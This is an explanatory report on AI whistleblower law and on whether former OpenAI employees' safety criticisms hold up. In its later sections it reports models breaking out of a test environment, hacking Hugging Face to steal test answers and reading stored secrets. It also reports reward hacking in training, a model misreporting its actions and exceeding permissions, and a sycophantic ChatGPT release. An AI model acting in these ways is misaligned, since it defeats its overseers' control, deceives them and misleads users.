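The signatories' influence on legislation is easier to see in its supporters' arguments than in any drafting the signatories did. Sayidali and colleagues open their case for a federal law with Kokotajlo's choice. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Republican senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites AI companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as the reason for his bill. Lessig, the signatories' lawyer, has commented on California's law.

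### Federal protection in late 2026

The United States still has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most of the dangers that worried the "Right to Warn" signers were not illegal.

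Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

The main proposal to close the gap is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced with five senators from both parties. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI employees, so they could report a danger without first identifying a broken law. It would also bar companies from making employees agree in advance to private arbitration of such disputes. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to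 the annual defence bill.

None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. Not every safety group treats whistleblower protection as a top priority, either. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. But the coalition left whistleblower protections out of its minimum standards for a federal AI law and listed them only among other measures that deserve attention.

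### California's law

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from preventing certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks they have reasonable cause to believe exist, or retaliating when they do. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the permitted recipients as the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or authorised investigators at the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, give the whistleblower monthly updates on their response.

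SB 53's protections for reporting catastrophic risks have substantial limits. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not qualify. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it. Employees can still use the state's older protections to report violations of law, including violations of SB 53.

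According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, Lessig would have preferred to protect anyone who reports in good faith, a lower standard that SB 53 applies only to the anonymous internal channel. An employee can report a concern sincerely but be unable to show reasonable cause for it, especially when the company holds most of the evidence.

Under SB 53, a company can no longer use an exit agreement to stop a safety researcher from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. But the law does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it does not meet the letter's fourth request. It also does not give former employees a general right to criticise the company, which Kokotajlo had refused to give up for money. At OpenAI, their freedom to do so still depends largely on a promise the company made in May 2024.

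Congress could also override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such plan in June. By December the politics had shifted, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills on advanced AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

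## What have they said about OpenAI's safety record, and does the evidence support them?

The signatories' main criticisms are that OpenAI let products displace safety work, skipped required reviews of its models, had weak security and preparation for AGI, and made public safety claims without proving them. The evidence is strongest for the skipped reviews and the unproven claims. OpenAI's own disclosures in 2026 support the general worry about security, though not every detail. Whether products displaced safety work is harder to judge, because OpenAI could expand both at once.

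Campbell, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Adler made most of these criticisms. Krueger and Ngo explained their resignations in more general terms, and the "Right to Warn" letter that Hilton and Wainwright signed did not describe particular failures. Signing the brief does not make Wu, Sastry and Chowdhury witnesses to any of the four claims.

All twelve had left by the end of 2024, so none has inside knowledge of how OpenAI handled safety after that. The trial revealed little about that later period. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*, and the jury ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time.

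### Did products displace safety work?

Campbell told the jury on 7 May 2026 that people at OpenAI often talked about AGI and safety when she joined, before the company shifted its focus from research to products (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). She also said that about half of her team left the company rather than take another job there (Business Insider, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

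Saunders had made a similar criticism in 2024. His remark about not wanting to work for "the Titanic of AI" is hard to test because he was predicting a disaster, not describing anything OpenAI had done. In his Senate testimony that September, he credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said, without naming a launch, that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

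The release of GPT-4o in May 2024, three months after he left, fits his description. The Verge reported that a company representative anonymously told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety review into a single week, and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The representative also said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch "didn't cut corners". Both statements could be true if staff ran all the planned tests faster, but a shorter review leaves less time to investigate a strange result.

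OpenAI's main defence is that commercial products fund its mission. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, but said that building it without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. When OpenAI's side asked about computing power, she said commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported.

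They understood the mission differently. If OpenAI must build AGI itself, it needs a huge amount of money, and selling products is an obvious way to earn it. But under the Charter, OpenAI would also fulfil its mission by helping someone else achieve a good outcome, which might cost much less. Campbell's answer makes sense on that reading, although an organisation without advanced models of its own might have little influence on how others build theirs.

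Although she worked on safety, she also signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. She told the jury she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would move to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

The closure of two safety teams and the hurried GPT-4o review support the claim that OpenAI's priorities changed. They do not show how much safety work OpenAI lost overall, because some of the staff moved to other teams. OpenAI still publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, and in February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. Yearly figures for the staff and computing power OpenAI devoted to safety would be better evidence, but Saunders did not give the Senate any.

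### Did models skip safety reviews?

Campbell described a more specific failure. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before it had been evaluated by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Campbell said that this model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

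She worried that a company that lets people skip a review when the stakes are low may find it hard to require one when a model is dangerous. But Microsoft released this model, so the episode may show only that OpenAI could not make its largest partner wait.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave evidence in a video deposition that the jury watched the day before Campbell testified. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* reported that she called Altman's statement false. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

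The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire Altman, also testified that he had wrongly claimed that the model had legal clearance. Business Insider's report of her testimony also places this launch in India, but TechCrunch describes the model launched there only as a version of GPT-4. These were probably separate incidents. If so, Murati's account does not directly confirm Campbell's.

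Murati's first-hand testimony, given under oath, established that Altman's account of the legal advice differed from Kwon's. This does not prove that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. Altman testified the following week, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", but this does not explain the discrepancy.

Neither Campbell nor Murati said that these models had hurt anyone. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* reports that Helen Toner, another director who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board was worried mainly about his leadership and his relationships with investors, not ChatGPT's safety. The testimony supports the claim that OpenAI's review process was unreliable in 2023, but not the claim that the company knowingly released a dangerous model.

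### Were security and preparation for AGI weak?

In his most serious allegation, Saunders told the Senate that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes his explanation at the hearing that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow researchers down because one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity".

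He was one of the engineers with that access, and lying to Congress is a crime, so his account deserves weight. But he did not describe the vulnerabilities in his written testimony, nor did he claim that anyone had used them. He also said that AGI could plausibly arrive within three years and that he and other employees who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready. He expected the company to answer that it was improving.

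Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI's planning and said he never saw the growth in safety spending he had hoped for. After OpenAI opposed California's AI bill, SB 1047, he and Saunders wrote to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). That is a judgement about motives, and OpenAI could have opposed this bill while sincerely wanting a different one.

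The strongest evidence on preparation came two years later, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development.

OpenAI then published a technical report on what its staff had missed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team had noticed agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call investigated the alarm and let the test continue. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored secrets, including login details for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found that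 it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around obstacles by unintended methods, which may have made such behaviour more likely. It acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Saunders had described a different problem, people stealing models, so the incident can't confirm what OpenAI's access controls were like before he left in February 2024. But he had also told senators that advanced AI might carry out cyberattacks by itself and that OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems. The first warning proved correct within two years. The second also looks reasonable, though in this case OpenAI failed to contain models whose hacking abilities it was already testing.

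OpenAI replied that it had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Based on later testing, it believes those safeguards "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). This is relevant to the risk from publicly available models, but it is less reassuring about research inside the company, where staff will sometimes need to test a model without its safeguards and must rely on the test environment to contain it.

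The company's response was substantial. It paused much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same year, describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment check that a model must pass before staff can use it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

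Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes during their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The number of incidents depends partly on how much and how hard the institute tested each model, so it can't be used to rank them. It does fit Saunders's view that the pressure to develop AI quickly affects the whole industry, and it gives little support to the idea that OpenAI was unusually careless.

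### Did OpenAI prove its public safety claims?

Adler has argued that OpenAI should publish evidence for its safety claims instead of asking people to trust it. He led its product safety team in 2021 and later its tests for dangerous capabilities, so he knows what the company could measure. But he left in November 2024, and his criticisms of later products rely on public information and his own tests.

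In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged some of their delusions, then withdrew it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), which he posted on the forum LessWrong as sjadler, Adler explained that the company had missed the problem because it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. He tested the model himself after OpenAI's fix and called the results "extremely weird" in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He concluded that better tests would help but that controlling a model's behaviour was still very difficult.

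Adler returned to the subject in an October 2025 opinion article for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Altman had just announced that OpenAI had reduced ChatGPT's mental health risks enough to allow erotic content for verified adults. In 2021, Adler's team had found that a customer's role-playing game, built on OpenAI's models, was producing sexual content, some of it involving children. OpenAI banned erotic uses, partly because it had no safe way to manage users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots, and Adler wanted to know what had changed since then.

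He acknowledged that OpenAI wanted its products to be safe and had just published figures on how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis. But it had not published earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether its changes had worked. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps every three months, like those social media companies publish on other harms. He also noted that a basic test for sycophancy would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

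OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would treat anyone whose age was uncertain as under 18. Altman said the change was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" and not a retreat from mental health protections. These replies address how OpenAI would keep children away from adult content, but not Adler's question about vulnerable adults.

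In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely. Its age checks made too many errors, and advisers had warned about the danger to users' mental health, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). The company also had commercial reasons to postpone it and concentrate on other products. But five months after Altman said the company was ready, its staff and advisers were raising objections similar to Adler's. The episode supports his criticism of the announcement, but it also shows that people inside OpenAI could still help stop a product.

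### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI's best answer to the claim that it puts products first is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

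*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe both inside the company and "when we ship it to users". OpenAI ran alignment tests on the model, got a bad result and gave up a valuable product, the outcome the signatories had wanted from its safety process. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

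The decision is weaker evidence about the period the twelve criticised, when OpenAI had different models and safety rules. OpenAI made it two months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, while Alabama's attorney general was investigating, so outside pressure may have influenced it. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions could be a commercial liability as well as a danger. The decision shows that a safety test could stop a release in September 2026, but not that one would have done so in 2023 or would do so if a competitor were about to reach AGI.

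### Are the signatories biased?

OpenAI has answered the group's criticism partly by pointing out that some of its members work for Anthropic. This is fair to mention, because Anthropic's staff benefit if customers and recruits think OpenAI is unsafe. Markov was working at Anthropic when he signed the brief, but he also had savings in OpenAI equity, which he had mentioned to Goldman, and these gave him a reason to want OpenAI to do well. Outsiders can't tell which interest was larger.

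Markov's accusations were mainly about Altman's honesty over the exit agreements. The people who made the detailed safety claims are harder to accuse of working for a rival, since Campbell and Kokotajlo went to nonprofits and Adler writes independently. They could still be biased in other ways. Forecasters and writers who warn about AI get more attention when people are worried about it, and former employees may remember a company more harshly after it closes their team.

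Some of Campbell's testimony hurt the side that called her. OpenAI's lawyers got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. She had no inside knowledge of xAI, and doing better than one competitor does not make OpenAI safe. But a witness who only wanted to damage OpenAI would probably have avoided the comparison.

Several of the most important facts do not depend on the signatories' honesty. An OpenAI representative described the one-week review of GPT-4o, and the company admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy and that its staff had missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has not confirmed Saunders's account of the access controls. A reader who distrusts him has good reason to set that allegation aside, but would still have to explain OpenAI's admissions.
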